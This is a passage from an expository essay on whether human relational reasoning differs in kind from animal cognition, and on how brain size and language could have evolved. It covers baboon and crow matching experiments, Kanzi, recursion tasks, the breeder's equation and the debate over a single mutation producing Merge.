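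The hint is weaker now than it was in 2008. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), Taylor Webb, Holyoak himself and Hongjing Lu found that GPT-3, a neural network without such purpose-built machinery, matched or beat college students on most of their analogy problems. The result doesn't show how human brains solve analogies, and GPT-3 had learned from an enormous amount of human writing. But it is harder to argue that a network needs special machinery for roles to solve analogies.

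### Matching relations, and how to pass by measuring variety

The best-known animal test of relational reasoning is relational matching. The subject sees a pair of identical pictures, AA, and has to choose another pair that match each other, BB, over a pair that differ, CD. If it first sees EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. The first pair shares no picture with either choice, so matching individual pictures doesn't help. The psychologist David Premack regarded the task as an implicit form of analogy.

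Penn and colleagues think an animal could pass without comparing any relations. It could judge how varied the sample looks and choose the display with about the same variety. Entropy, a measure from information theory, puts a number on this:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the fraction of the display that each kind of picture makes up, and the sum runs over all the kinds. With sixteen identical pictures, p is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so H is 0 bits. With sixteen different pictures, each p is 1/16 and its logarithm is −4, so each picture contributes a quarter of a bit and H is 4 bits. Two different pictures contribute half a bit each, so H is only 1 bit. With two identical pictures, H is 0 bits, just as it is with sixteen.

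An animal that judges "same" and "different" by how varied the pictures are should find "different" much harder to recognise in a pair than in a large display, but "same" just as easy. Fagot, Wasserman and Young (2001), in *Discriminating the Relation Between Relations*, trained two baboons on displays of sixteen pictures, and the baboons then matched displays of pictures they had never seen. Penn and colleagues report that when the researchers cut the sample from sixteen pictures to two, the baboons fell to chance on the "different" trials but did as well as ever on the "same" trials. Two people who did the same task were barely affected by the change.

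The lopsided result is good evidence that those two baboons were responding to variety. If small displays had just confused them, they should have done worse on both kinds of trial. Wasserman, Fagot and Young (2001), in *Same-different conceptualization by baboons (Papio papio)*, found something similar in a simpler task, where baboons reported whether the pictures in one display were the same or different. With mixed displays, the baboons' answers depended strongly on how varied the pictures were, and entropy described those answers better than several other measures.

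The contrast with humans is less certain, because the human data come from only two people. In a larger experiment with a similar task, up to a fifth of the human participants responded mainly to variety, so people can evidently use that strategy too, even if most prefer another.

### Crows, apes and baboons that pass with pairs

Some animals pass the test when each display has two items. Jennifer Vonk reported in 2003 that three orangutans and a gorilla did so without any training in symbols. In *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning* (2015), Anna Smirnova, Zoya Zorina and colleagues first trained two hooded crows to match pictures that were alike in colour, shape or number. From the start, the crows could then match pairs by the relation between their items, without being trained to.

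Symbols also seem to help. Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen (1997) tested five chimpanzees. The four that had earlier learned to use tokens for "same" and "different" or for numbers passed, while the fifth, which had no such training, failed. One explanation is that a token lets a chimpanzee treat a relation as an object and compare it with another. Words have a similar effect on children. Stella Christie and Dedre Gentner found that three-year-olds choose at random between the two pairs but do far better when the experimenter uses a word such as "double".

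*Concept Learning in Animals*, a 2008 review by Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues, stresses how alike humans and other animals are. Yet it suggests that humans and symbol-trained apes may use a different process on these tasks from other animals. The results from the untrained orangutans and crows make that boundary hard to defend.

Gentner and Christie argued in their commentary that variety can't explain success with pairs. Penn and colleagues replied that it can, because AA still has 0 bits of variety and AB still has 1. On their account, training with tokens may only have taught the chimpanzees to notice this small difference. The arithmetic is right, but the reply also applies to children. If no version of relational matching can reveal reasoning about relations, a child who passes hasn't shown any either, and the evidence for a human difference has to come from other tests.

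Another experiment separates two ways of using variety. In *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations*, Flemming, Thompson and Fagot (2013) tested eight baboons and eight people with displays of four shapes. Both groups first learned to match displays whose shapes were all the same or all different. The researchers then added mixed displays, which the subjects had to match to one or the other. An animal matching by amount of variety should match AAAB to "same", because its variety of 0.81 bits is closer to the 0 bits of an all-same display than to the 2 bits of an all-different one.

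| Sample | Entropy in bits | Choice if matching the nearest variety | What baboons and people mostly chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAA | 0 | same | same |
| AAAB | 0.81 | same | different |
| AABB | 1.0 | either | different |
| AABC | 1.5 | different | different |
| ABCD | 2.0 | different | different |

The baboons' answers followed the human pattern almost exactly. Both species chose at chance when the odd shape was at either end of the row. Flemming and colleagues conclude that baboons, like people, sort displays into the categories "same" and "different".

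This removes a contrast that Penn and colleagues had used to support their view. They had written that people draw a sharp line between no variety and any variety, whereas animals' responses change gradually with the amount of variety. The eight baboons came from a larger group and had already passed relational matching with pairs, so they don't represent the average baboon, but some baboons clearly draw the same line as people. The main hypothesis survives, because an animal could draw that line with a simple threshold, treating any visible variety as "different". Penn and colleagues had said in 2008 that sorting displays by a threshold was not evidence of reasoning about roles.

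Evidence from infants suggests that humans don't start life with the kind of symbol that Penn and colleagues consider distinctively human. Hochmann (2022), in *Representations of Abstract Relations in Infancy*, measured the pupils of 10- to 12-month-olds as they listened to repeated syllables. The infants recognised sameness in new sequences of four syllables but not of five or six. Infants with a single mental symbol for "same" should have recognised it in six syllables as well as four. So should infants who were measuring variety, since six identical syllables are no more varied than four. The infants seem instead to have kept track of individual syllables until there were too many to remember.

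### Tests that variety cannot pass

In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008), Wasserman complained that Penn and colleagues had dismissed every existing test without saying what an animal would have to do to convince them. He also compared a newborn baby to a newly hatched pigeon. Both move clumsily, barely sense their surroundings, cannot speak and show no sign of reasoning about relations. Nobody concludes from the baby's failure that humans lack the ability, and a pigeon's later failures may partly reflect its upbringing, since no pigeon has been raised like a child.

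Penn and colleagues gave the familiar answer that even intensively taught animals fall far short of an ordinary child. They agreed that human reasoning needs the right experience to develop, but held that only humans are born with the potential for it. They answered the first complaint with an appendix describing more than a dozen experiments that could prove them wrong. In one, an animal watches balls on a balance and sees that A is heavier than B, B than C, C than D and D than E. It then has to predict whether B or D will go down when the two are weighed against each other, without having seen them together. In another, it watches someone open a box by pressing three buttons in a certain order, then has to open a different box by pulling three bolts in that order.

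The psychologist Graeme Halford, with Steven Phillips and William Wilson, proposed tests of a simpler ability. They agreed that recognising matching structures explains much that is distinctive about human thought, but traced this ability to working memory, specifically the ability to attach items to slots and rearrange them. An experimenter could hide food in the upper of two boxes, move both boxes elsewhere and see whether the animal still looks in the upper one. Halford and colleagues also saw a form of analogy in learning-set problems like Harlow's. A monkey that finds nothing under one new object and switches at once to the other may be fitting both into a pattern with one rewarded and one unrewarded place. Penn and colleagues predicted that many animals would pass these tests, because reasoning about roles requires attaching items to slots but also requires more.

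Older experiments had come closer to testing roles, with unclear results. In 1981 researchers reported that a chimpanzee named Sarah could judge analogies such as padlock is to key as tin can is to can opener. She was also good at analogies between geometric shapes, but when later researchers varied the shapes more carefully, they found that she was counting how many features changed within each pair. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling because each involved two changes. Nobody has repeated her success with padlocks and cans, so Penn and colleagues give it little weight. Still, counting the changes in the shapes and comparing the totals goes some way beyond recognising that two things look alike.

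Five-year-old children easily use scale models to find hidden objects, and researchers have also tested whether chimpanzees can. Seven chimpanzees watched an experimenter hide a miniature can of soda behind a miniature object, then looked for the real can in the full-sized space. Six did better than chance. When the hiding places all looked alike, so that the chimpanzees could only go by position, two of the seven succeeded. Even those two might have memorised which position in the model matched which real one, because the four positions never changed.

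Povinelli's experiment on weight is perhaps the most telling, although he had not yet published it in full in 2008. Chimpanzees learned to sort two identical-looking balls into different containers by weight. They also saw that only some balls knocked an apple loose after rolling down a ramp. When offered a heavy and a light ball to roll, they chose at random. They could still sort the balls correctly, so they felt the difference in weight, but they didn't treat it as the reason a ball knocked the apple loose.

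Failures are harder to interpret than successes. *Non-adjacent visual dependency learning in chimpanzees*, a study of how chimpanzees learn rules about separated symbols, warns that animals may notice something without showing it in their behaviour, and that proving they can't learn something usually takes long training. In another experiment, baboons had already learned to sort pictures by whether they matched and objects by whether they were food. They then needed an average of 14,576 more trials to learn to report whether two objects belonged to the same category, food or non-food. If the experiment had stopped after 5,000 trials, it would have been reported as evidence that baboons can't do this. But the number of trials they needed may also be reason to doubt that they do it the way people do.

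### Whether language is the cause

Many researchers accept that humans reason about relations far better than other animals and attribute this to language. Penn and colleagues disagree with this explanation, partly because of the case of a man who had lost his grammar to brain damage. He could neither produce nor understand sentences and had no words left for beliefs or wants, yet he managed the family finances and passed tests of causal reasoning and theory of mind. Some patients with dementia show the reverse, with fairly normal language and poor reasoning about relations.

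However, that man had had language for most of his life, and he may have kept concepts that he could never have acquired without it. Penn and colleagues concede that learning a language may rewire the brain, but then we need to explain why it rewires only human brains. Attempts to teach language to apes bear directly on that question. The strongest case for the apes is Kanzi, the bonobo who later followed imaginary juice from cup to cup.

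Kanzi began to use lexigrams, printed symbols that stand for words, after watching people try to teach them to his adoptive mother. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (1993), in *Language Comprehension in Ape and Child*, compared him at age eight with a two-year-old girl named Alia, who had grown up with similar training. They asked both to carry out 660 spoken requests, most of them new and some deliberately strange. Kanzi carried out about 72 per cent correctly and Alia about 66 per cent. He could usually tell a request to put one thing in another from the same request with the things reversed, so he wasn't just picking out the nouns and guessing.

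Kanzi and Alia differed greatly in producing language. Kanzi's utterances stayed at an average of about 1.15 units (a unit is one lexigram, gesture or word), while Alia's rose from 1.91 to 3.19 during the study. Most of Kanzi's utterances were single symbols, usually requests, and he did not progress to sentences even after years of further practice. His vocal tract can't explain this, because he pointed to symbols on a board instead of speaking.

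Robert Truswell (2017), in *Dendrophobia in Bonobo Comprehension of Spoken English*, also found a gap in Kanzi's understanding. When a request joined two things with "and", such as two objects to fetch, Kanzi got about 22 per cent right, compared with 68 per cent for Alia. He tended to deal with one and ignore the other. A listener who knows grammar treats "the milk and the dog" as a single unit that fills a single role. Truswell concluded that Kanzi understood the order of words without grouping them into phrases. However, Kanzi and Alia each received fewer than twenty such requests, and a bonobo might forget one of two objects, though Kanzi coped with many other requests that named two things.

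### Nested sequences

Grouping becomes most powerful when a group can contain another of the same type. In "the rat that the cat chased ate the cheese", one clause sits inside another, and further clauses could go inside that one. Linguists call this recursion. In *The Faculty of Language* (2002), Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that recursion might be the only part of language unique to humans. Chomsky has also argued that it came from a single mutation. Penn and colleagues agreed in 2008 that the kind of recursion found in human language looked uniquely human, but they believed that much else about language and thought was unique as well.

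Testing animals for recursion is difficult because they could recognise many nested patterns without it. European starlings learned to distinguish songs in which some number of rattles came before the same number of warbles. A grammar with nesting can generate that pattern, but a bird can also recognise it by roughly comparing the numbers of rattles and warbles.

In *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, Stephen Ferrigno, Samuel Cheyette and colleagues (2020) used a task in which counting doesn't help. Subjects learned to touch brackets on a screen in set sequences such as { } and { [ ] }. Then they got a new combination, two round and two square brackets, with no instruction about the order. They could nest one pair inside the other, as in ( [ ] ), cross the pairs, as in ( [ ) ], or finish one pair before starting the next.

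Children aged three to five often nested the new brackets, and so did American adults and adults of the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon, many of whom have had little schooling. The three rhesus macaques did so too, but only after extra exposure to such sequences. Cantlon and Piantadosi were among the researchers, and the monkeys' success with more practice fits their view well. In *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (2022), Diana Liao, Katharina Brecht and colleagues then gave the task to two carrion crows. The crows did about as well as the children and did not need the macaques' extra training.

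Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot (2023) think associative learning can explain the crows' nested sequences. Suppose a crow has learned to touch opening brackets first and to follow each with its partner. After touching ( and then [, the most recent bracket in its memory is [, so it touches ], which leaves only ). The result is a nested sequence, although the crow never represented one pair as inside another. The same explanation could apply to children, since nobody asked them to describe what they were doing. The task also goes only one or two levels deep. People rarely go much deeper in speech and soon get lost when they try, but they can understand the principle and apply it to new material, and nobody has shown that a crow can.

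### Calls in combination

Kanzi and the crows learned from people. Two studies from 2025 instead recorded wild apes' own calls to test whether the calls have compositional meaning, in which the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. In the simplest form, the meanings add up, so a "blond dancer" is someone who is blond and is a dancer. In the more complex form, one part changes the other, so a "bad dancer" is someone who dances badly, not necessarily a bad person.

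In *Extensive compositionality in wild bonobos* (2025), Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend analysed 700 recordings from the Kokolopori reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For each recording, they noted about 300 features of the situation, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. They used these features to estimate the meaning of each call, much as linguists infer a word's meaning from the words that appear around it. Four call combinations appeared to be compositional, and three of those were of the more complex form.

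In *Versatile use of chimpanzee call combinations promotes meaning expansion*, Cédric Girard-Buttoz, Catherine Crockford and colleagues (2025) studied more than 4,000 vocalisations by 53 chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast. They examined 16 combinations of two calls. Some seemed to add the meanings of their parts, some made a meaning more specific, and some occurred in situations that neither call alone would suggest.

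Combining meaningful signals therefore probably goes back at least to the last common ancestor, although the two lines of apes could also have developed it separately. The findings are correlations between calls and situations, and it would take experiments with recorded calls to show how other apes understand the combinations. The combinations are also short, and few compared with the well over a hundred ordered pairs that a chimpanzee with a dozen call types could in principle make. Neither study found a call pair forming part of a larger phrase, as pairs of words do in human language.

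### What each view has trouble explaining

If humans simply have more of what apes have, Kanzi should have made slow progress, but his utterances did not get longer over the years. The chimpanzees that sorted balls by weight pose a similar problem, since they had the information and failed to use it for a new purpose. Someone who defends a difference in degree can say that working memory is too small in both cases. That may be true, but they would still have to explain why an ape can understand a request with several words and almost never produce one, and why a ball's weight should take up more memory at the top of a ramp than beside a container.

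Penn and colleagues have more trouble explaining animals that show part of the ability. If only one species has a role-based system, it is not obvious why crows match pairs by their relation without training, why baboons separate "same" from "different" at the same point people do, or why bonobos combine calls so that one changes the meaning of another. They can explain each result more simply, and some of these explanations are convincing, but the simpler explanations often fit the human results too. Young children are also a problem for their view. A three-year-old who guesses at random until someone says "double" seems to be acquiring the ability with help, and a sharp difference between adult minds could have grown out of a modest one at birth.

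## How small inherited changes add up over generations

Even a modest difference between human and chimpanzee newborns needs an evolutionary explanation. Darwin's was natural selection, which happens whenever individuals vary, children inherit some of that variation, and individuals with certain variants leave more surviving children than others. The average of the next generation then moves slightly towards the more successful variants, and the process repeats from the new average.

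Repeated rounds of selection are important because selection can only act on individuals who exist. No early hominin had a brain of modern size, so selection could not have favoured brains that large. But once the average brain size has risen a little, new mutations and new combinations of old genes produce a few individuals whose brains are slightly larger than the previous maximum.

### The breeder's equation

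Plant and animal breeders predict the change from one generation to the next with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the trait's average among the individuals that breed minus its average in their whole generation. R, the response, is the average among their offspring minus the average in the parents' whole generation. The heritability, h², is the fraction of S that reaches the offspring, between 0 and 1. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* defines it as the share of a trait's total variance that comes from additive genetic variation, meaning genetic differences whose effects add together and so pass predictably from parent to child.

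Suppose the plants in a field have ten branches on average, and a breeder keeps seed only from plants that average 14. The selected plants exceed the field average by four branches, so S is 4. If the next generation averages 11 branches, the gain, R, is 1 and the heritability is R/S, or 0.25. The parents' other three extra branches came from things like better soil, which the offspring did not inherit. *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching* reports ten generations of this kind of selection in the small weed *Arabidopsis*, with heritability estimated by plotting the accumulated response against the accumulated selection.

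Heritability describes differences within one population in a particular environment. A heritability of 0.4 for brain size means that genetic differences account for 40 per cent of the variation in brain size within that population, not that 40 per cent of anyone's brain comes from their genes.

### How much selection the human brain needed

Saniotis, Henneberg and colleagues (2014) report in *Messing with the mind* that the hominin braincase grew from about 450 to 1,350 cm³ over roughly 3 million years. At 25 years per generation, that is 900 cm³ in 120,000 generations, or an average of 0.0075 cm³ per generation, the volume of a cube just under two millimetres wide. At 23 years per generation, the average would be about 0.007 cm³.

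For heritability, *Characterizing the Evolutionary Path(s) to Early Homo*, a study of fossil hominins, uses 0.4, which is close to the most common value for skull traits in a primate model. The selection differential is then

S = R / h² = 0.0075 / 0.4 ≈ 0.019 cm³

So the individuals who became parents needed brains only 0.019 cm³ larger, on average, than those of their generation as a whole.

Individuals ordinarily vary by far more than that. Weber (2023), in *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, reports a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) in cranial capacity of about 64 cm³ for the earliest hominins and 155 cm³ for Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* together. The required difference is therefore between 1/3,400 and 1/8,300 of a standard deviation. Both groups mix species or long periods, so the spread within a single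 population was probably smaller, but even if it was half as large, the required selection would still be tiny.

The same result means that the larger-brained half of an early hominin population would have needed about 10,007 surviving children for every 10,000 in the smaller-brained half, assuming brain volume followed a bell curve with the early spread. This advantage is too small for any field study to detect.

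Selection this weak raises the possibility that there was no selection at all. Averages also drift by chance, because some individuals leave more children for reasons unrelated to the trait. An average typically drifts by the standard deviation multiplied by √(h²t/N), where t is the number of generations and N is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals who breed. The study of early *Homo* assumes an effective population size of 21,000. At that size, 120,000 generations of drift would typically move average brain volume by about 96 cm³ using the early standard deviation, or 235 cm³ using the later one. Chance could therefore explain a fair amount of change in either direction, but it is unlikely to explain 900 cm³.

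The calculation also assumes that heritable variation never ran out. Breeders who select for one trait over a long period often find that progress stops, and a modern brain would have been about 14 standard deviations above the early average, so mutation has to keep supplying new variation. *Genetic architectures of brain-related traits are shaped by strong selective constraints* gives some reason to think it could, because it finds that mutations at many places in the genome can affect these traits. The changes in growth can also be simple. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* (Arold, 2021) attributes the human brain's size mainly to a fast fetal growth rate that continues into early infancy, through changes in the activity of a few regulatory genes. Extending this fast growth slightly makes the brain slightly larger.

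These figures are for brain volume, which is a poor measure of intelligence. Saniotis and colleagues estimate that brain size explains at best about 10 per cent of the variation in intelligence among people, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32. If selection favoured intelligence, and volume increased only through that correlation, selection on intelligence would have had to be about three times as strong as in the figures above, which is still very weak. They also point out that hominin bodies grew during the same period. The brain's diameter grew by about 44 per cent, which they consider comparable to the increase in height. Volume is also a weak guide to how many nerve cells a brain contains or how they connect.

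### From a patch of skin to a camera eye

Tripling the size of an organ is simpler than building a new one. *A Pessimistic Estimate of the Time Required for an Eye to Evolve* (1994), by the Swedish zoologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger, is the best-known calculation for a complex organ. It starts with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer and a layer of dark pigment. In their sequence, the patch first sinks into a cup, whose rim shades some of the cells and so indicates the direction of the light. The opening then narrows, as in a pinhole camera, which sharpens the image but lets in less light. Finally, part of the transparent filling becomes denser towards its centre and forms a lens.

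Nilsson and Pelger divided this sequence into 1,829 steps, each a 1 per cent change in some length or optical property, and used the physics of light to check that the image kept getting sharper. Because each step multiplies some quantity by 1.01, the total change is 1.01 to the power of 1,829, or about 80 million-fold. The steps change different parts, so the finished eye isn't 80 million times larger than the patch.

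"A Pessimistic Estimate of the Time Required for an Eye to Evolve" uses a version of the breeder's equation to convert the steps in the eye's evolution into time. It assumes a heritability of 0.5, a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the average, and a selection differential of one hundredth of a standard deviation. Their product is a change of 0.005 per cent per generation. At that rate the whole sequence takes about 364,000 generations, which is less than half a million years for small animals that breed every year.

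This work is a calculation about one possible evolutionary path. People sometimes describe it as a computer simulation of evolution, but it does not simulate an evolving population. The calculation assumes that light-sensitive cells already exist, that the nervous system can use a better image as soon as the eye provides one, that sharper vision always helps, and that suitable variation is always available.

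The brain's growth looks modest by comparison. A tripling in volume takes only about 110 steps of 1 per cent, which leaves nearly 1,100 generations for each, and the selection required is at most about a thirtieth of what Nilsson and Pelger called pessimistic. But a larger brain is only part of what has to be explained, and nobody has a model for reasoning like the one for the eye. Nilsson and Pelger could use optics to calculate how sharp an image each intermediate form of the eye would produce. There is no agreed list of stages between an ape's grasp of relations and a human's, and no formula for how well an animal would reason at each stage. The eye model is a counterexample to the general claim that small useful steps can't build anything complex, but it isn't evidence that human reasoning arose that way.

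### What the skulls show

Fossil skulls can at least show how brain volume changed. Weber compiled brain volumes for 193 hominin fossils, from 7.3 million to 10,000 years ago. The first three rows below give his averages and standard deviations. The last two rows come from *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* and cover two late, very small-brained species that Weber left out of his main analysis.

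| Fossils | Brain volume in cm³ |
|---|---|
| Early hominins, *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 454 ± 64 |
| Early and middle *Homo*, including *H. erectus* | 1,012 ± 255 |
| Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* | 1,443 ± 155 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | about 430 |
| *Homo naledi* | 465 to 610 |

Weber fitted a series of joined straight lines to brain volume over time and estimated from the data where the slope changed. It changed about 2.1 million years ago and again about 113,000 years ago, though the second date is very uncertain. Brains had grown only slowly for millions of years before the first change. He calls the major changes in human evolution "quantum leaps", but a change in slope is a change in the speed of growth rather than a jump in size. He also concedes that whether a change looks like a leap depends on the observer. An archaeologist 40,000 years from now might see the past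 century of computing as a single leap, because the millions of small steps would not have survived.

Weber's lines don't account for which species each skull belongs to, so they don't show how the average rose. Brains may have grown within each species, or each species may have stayed much the same while larger-brained species replaced smaller-brained ones. Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge defended the second view in the 1970s as part of their theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which species change quickly when they form and then hardly at all.

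In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues used 285 fossils to test whether hominin brains grew larger within species. For each fossil, they separated the average date of its species from how much earlier or later than that average the individual lived. After they allowed for body mass, later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier members, but later species did not have larger brains simply because they were later. New species kept the gains of the old ones. Brains grew faster within more recent species, and fastest within Neanderthals.

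Dates, body masses and species labels are all uncertain for such fossils, so Püschel and colleagues ran their analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, each with a different plausible family tree, and got much the same result. One weakness is that 184 of the 285 individuals had no body mass estimate of their own and were assigned one from the range for their species. Other work gives a similar answer. According to Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, Andrew Du and colleagues attributed 64 to 88 per cent of the growth to change within lineages, depending on how many species they recognised.

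*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* disputes that brain volume grew smoothly. It describes repeated periods in which brain volume stood still, in single regions or across the whole Old World, and argues that change within species should have left a more even record. The two findings may be compatible, because growth within species can happen in episodes. Ben-Dor and Barkai cite an analysis by Philip Gingerich that found alternating phases of standstill and growth, with the first growth phase starting about 2 million years ago.

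Brain growth in episodes would not require strong selection either. If all 900 cm³ had accumulated in a tenth of the 3 million years, the larger-brained half of the early population would have needed about 10,074 children for every 10,000 in the other half, an advantage of less than 1 per cent. A jump in the fossil record also doesn't necessarily mean that brain size changed suddenly. Ben-Dor and Barkai report that most deposits can't resolve an episode shorter than about 10,000 years, or 400 generations.

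It is harder to explain why the growth continued in one direction for so long. Ben-Dor and Barkai cite a survey of 251 series of fossil measurements in which steady directional change best described only 5 per cent. More sensitive methods raised that to 13 per cent. Ben-Dor and Barkai suggest that hominins faced a problem that their own responses kept making worse, and many researchers think that culture or social life had such an effect. The breeder's equation does not explain why the selection lasted, since it takes the selection as given.

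*Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi* were exceptions to the trend. *H. floresiensis* stood about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, with a brain no larger than that of an *Australopithecus*. *H. naledi* lived in southern Africa at the same time as Neanderthals elsewhere, and perhaps as the first *Homo sapiens*. Weber attributes the small size of *H. floresiensis* to island dwarfing, which would mean that brains shrank in its lineage. Adding both species to his analysis hardly changed the results. Püschel and colleagues tested whether the two species followed a different pattern from the rest, and their main result also held.

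Evidence from human evolution suggests that brain volume is not equivalent to cognitive ability. Arold notes that *H. floresiensis* made tools as advanced as those of *Homo* species with brains three times as large. The brains of *Homo sapiens* have also shrunk somewhat since the end of the last ice age, even as people developed farming, writing and spacecraft.

### Wallace's objection

The arithmetic assumes that a slightly better brain was useful in every period of growth. In 1870, Wallace argued in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* that this could not be true. Selection cannot prepare an animal for future needs, so it can make the animal only as capable as its survival requires. Yet the peoples whom Victorians called savages had brains nearly as large as those of European scholars, and in Wallace's opinion their lives required little more intelligence than an ape's. They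 could also learn music and mathematics, which he thought their ancestors had no use for. He concluded that some higher intelligence had guided human evolution.

Wallace had lived for years among people in the Amazon and the Malay Archipelago, and he rated their abilities more highly than most of his contemporaries did, but he underestimated what their lives required. A hunter tracking an animal has to work out from faint marks what it is, how long ago it passed and where it is likely to go. Foragers also need to know a great many plants and keep track of complicated social obligations. Reasoning about what they cannot see is useful for all of these tasks.

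The other reply is that an ability selected for one use can serve others. For example, people read with powers of vision and speech that evolved for other purposes. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, or 200 generations, and until recently most people could not read, so selection has had little opportunity to produce a special ability for reading. Gould and the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba later called traits that acquire a new use in this way "exaptations". If Penn and colleagues are right that humans have a general ability to reason about roles, that ability could have helped with kinship and tools long before anyone used it to write a proof.

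This reply removes Wallace's need for a guiding intelligence, but it is easy to use too freely. Calling mathematics a by-product of something else explains it only if we can identify the earlier ability, show that it was useful at the time, and show that mathematicians depend on it.

Selection may not have favoured large brains directly. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In the model, brains expand because brain size is genetically correlated with the development of ovarian follicles, the structures in which eggs mature. The correlation arises when individuals face a challenging environment and, apparently, have a culture that accumulates knowledge. The model's fit to the fossils shows only that this history is possible, and a different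 model might fit them as well. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, propose to test the rival hypotheses by turning each into a model that predicts how brains and bodies grew, and comparing the predictions with the data.

### Whether one mutation could have produced language

The linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky accept that brains evolved gradually but make an exception for the core of language. In their book *Why Only Us* (2016), they reduce that core to an operation called Merge, which combines two items into a set and can then combine that set with another item. It joins "the" and "book", then joins the result to "bought", and so on without limit. They propose that a single mutation rewired the brain of one individual and made Merge possible.

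They have three main reasons. First, Merge seems to be all or nothing, because a procedure either can apply to its own results or it can't. In their words, "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield". Second, time was short, because they place the change between the appearance of anatomically modern humans about 200,000 years ago and the migration out of Africa about 60,000 years ago. Third, they think Merge was useful for thought before it was useful for communication, so the first individual to have it would have benefited even with nobody to talk to. Richard Dawkins, one of the best-known defenders of gradual evolution, has also written that there is no such thing as half-recursion and that a single mutation is not totally implausible.

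Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, argue that a simple description of what a brain does is very weak evidence of how many genetic changes it took to build. It is hard to imagine half-counting or half-walking on two legs, but nobody infers that counting or walking on two legs came from one mutation. They know of no case in which a single mutation has produced a new behaviour. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* makes the related objection that the name Merge covers several properties of syntax that could have evolved separately.

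Martins and Boeckx also sketch a possible two-step route. The first step would allow nested dependencies, in which links between related words sit one inside another, as in the sentence about the rat and the cat. The second, which takes more memory, would allow dependencies to cross, as they do in some Swiss German sentences.

In their reply, *All or nothing* (2019), Berwick and Chomsky reject this route. They argue that the distinction between nested and crossing dependencies comes from a theory about ordered strings of words, whereas Merge builds unordered sets. Each of the two proposed steps is also more complicated than Merge, which would still have to appear afterwards. These are serious objections to that route, but Berwick and Chomsky agree that a simple operation need not have a simple evolutionary history, and that many steps came before Merge. They still maintain that Merge itself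 appeared in one step. That is compatible with gradual genetic change, since the last of many small mutations could have completed a circuit that the earlier ones had nearly built.

de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, examined the argument from lack of time. They multiplied two probabilities, that a mutation with a given benefit occurs and that it then spreads to the whole population. They measured the benefit by a number s, where an individual with the mutation has 1 + s times as many offspring as one without it. If s is 1, the number of offspring doubles.

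A very beneficial mutation is much more likely to spread than a slightly beneficial one. By their formula, a mutation with a selective advantage (s) of 1 has about a 49 per cent chance of taking over, while one with an s of 0.01 has about a 1 per cent chance and usually disappears by chance while it is still rare. But very beneficial mutations are so rare that their better chance of spreading falls far short of making up for it. De Boer and colleagues assumed that the probability of a beneficial mutation falls exponentially with the size of the benefit, with an average s of 1/30. About one beneficial mutation in 20 then has an s of at least 0.1, and about one in ten trillion has an s of at least 1.

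They then simulated how a population would reach a total benefit of 1 by adding up successful mutations. It nearly always took several steps, and in almost every run at least one step had a benefit (s) between 0.1 and 0.4. Their assumptions imply that the average successful step is a little under 0.07, so reaching 1 would take roughly 15 steps. Small mutations spread slowly, but many can spread at once, so a short period does not favour a single large mutation.

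The average of 1/30 comes from a small set of measurements on viruses, because nobody has such data for humans. De Boer and colleagues deliberately chose a value that makes large mutations more likely than the virus data suggested. Even so, the chance of a mutation that doubled the number of offspring was one in ten trillion, so low that moderate errors in the average would not make one likely. A more important assumption is that Merge had an enormous benefit from the start. A first version with an s of 0.1 would not have been especially rare, and could probably still have spread in time. The model also assumes that each small step was useful by itself, which Berwick and Chomsky deny. The model removes their argument about time but leaves open whether a useful half-Merge could have existed.

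In *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*, Palazzolo (2025) suggests that an intermediate stage might be an animal that could group signals into units, and those into larger units, but only to a limited depth. One level of grouping would have been useful to an ancestor, and two levels would have been slightly more useful to a descendant. Berwick and Chomsky could answer that the limit is in the animal's memory and not in the grouping operation itself, just as someone who can multiply only small numbers in their head still understands multiplication. To decide between these views, researchers would need to find an animal that groups signals to a fixed depth and show that extra memory does not let it group them more deeply.

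## How more memory and processing can produce new abilities

If memory was the only limit on Palazzolo's intermediate animal, its descendants could have moved towards syntax by remembering a little more, without evolving a new operation. Some researchers explain the whole human mind this way. They think hominins evolved more neurons, which stored and passed on more information, and that this eventually made new kinds of thought possible. The last step would be a threshold effect, in which a small increase in one quantity allows something that was impossible below a certain level.

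### Counting neurons

Much of the evidence on neuron numbers comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. She and Roberto Lent devised a method that dissolves brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, so that counting a small sample gives a good estimate of the total. Humans have about 86 billion neurons. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* (2015) gives estimates of 33 billion for gorillas and 28 billion for chimpanzees, and *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* (2020) gives 6.4 billion for macaques.

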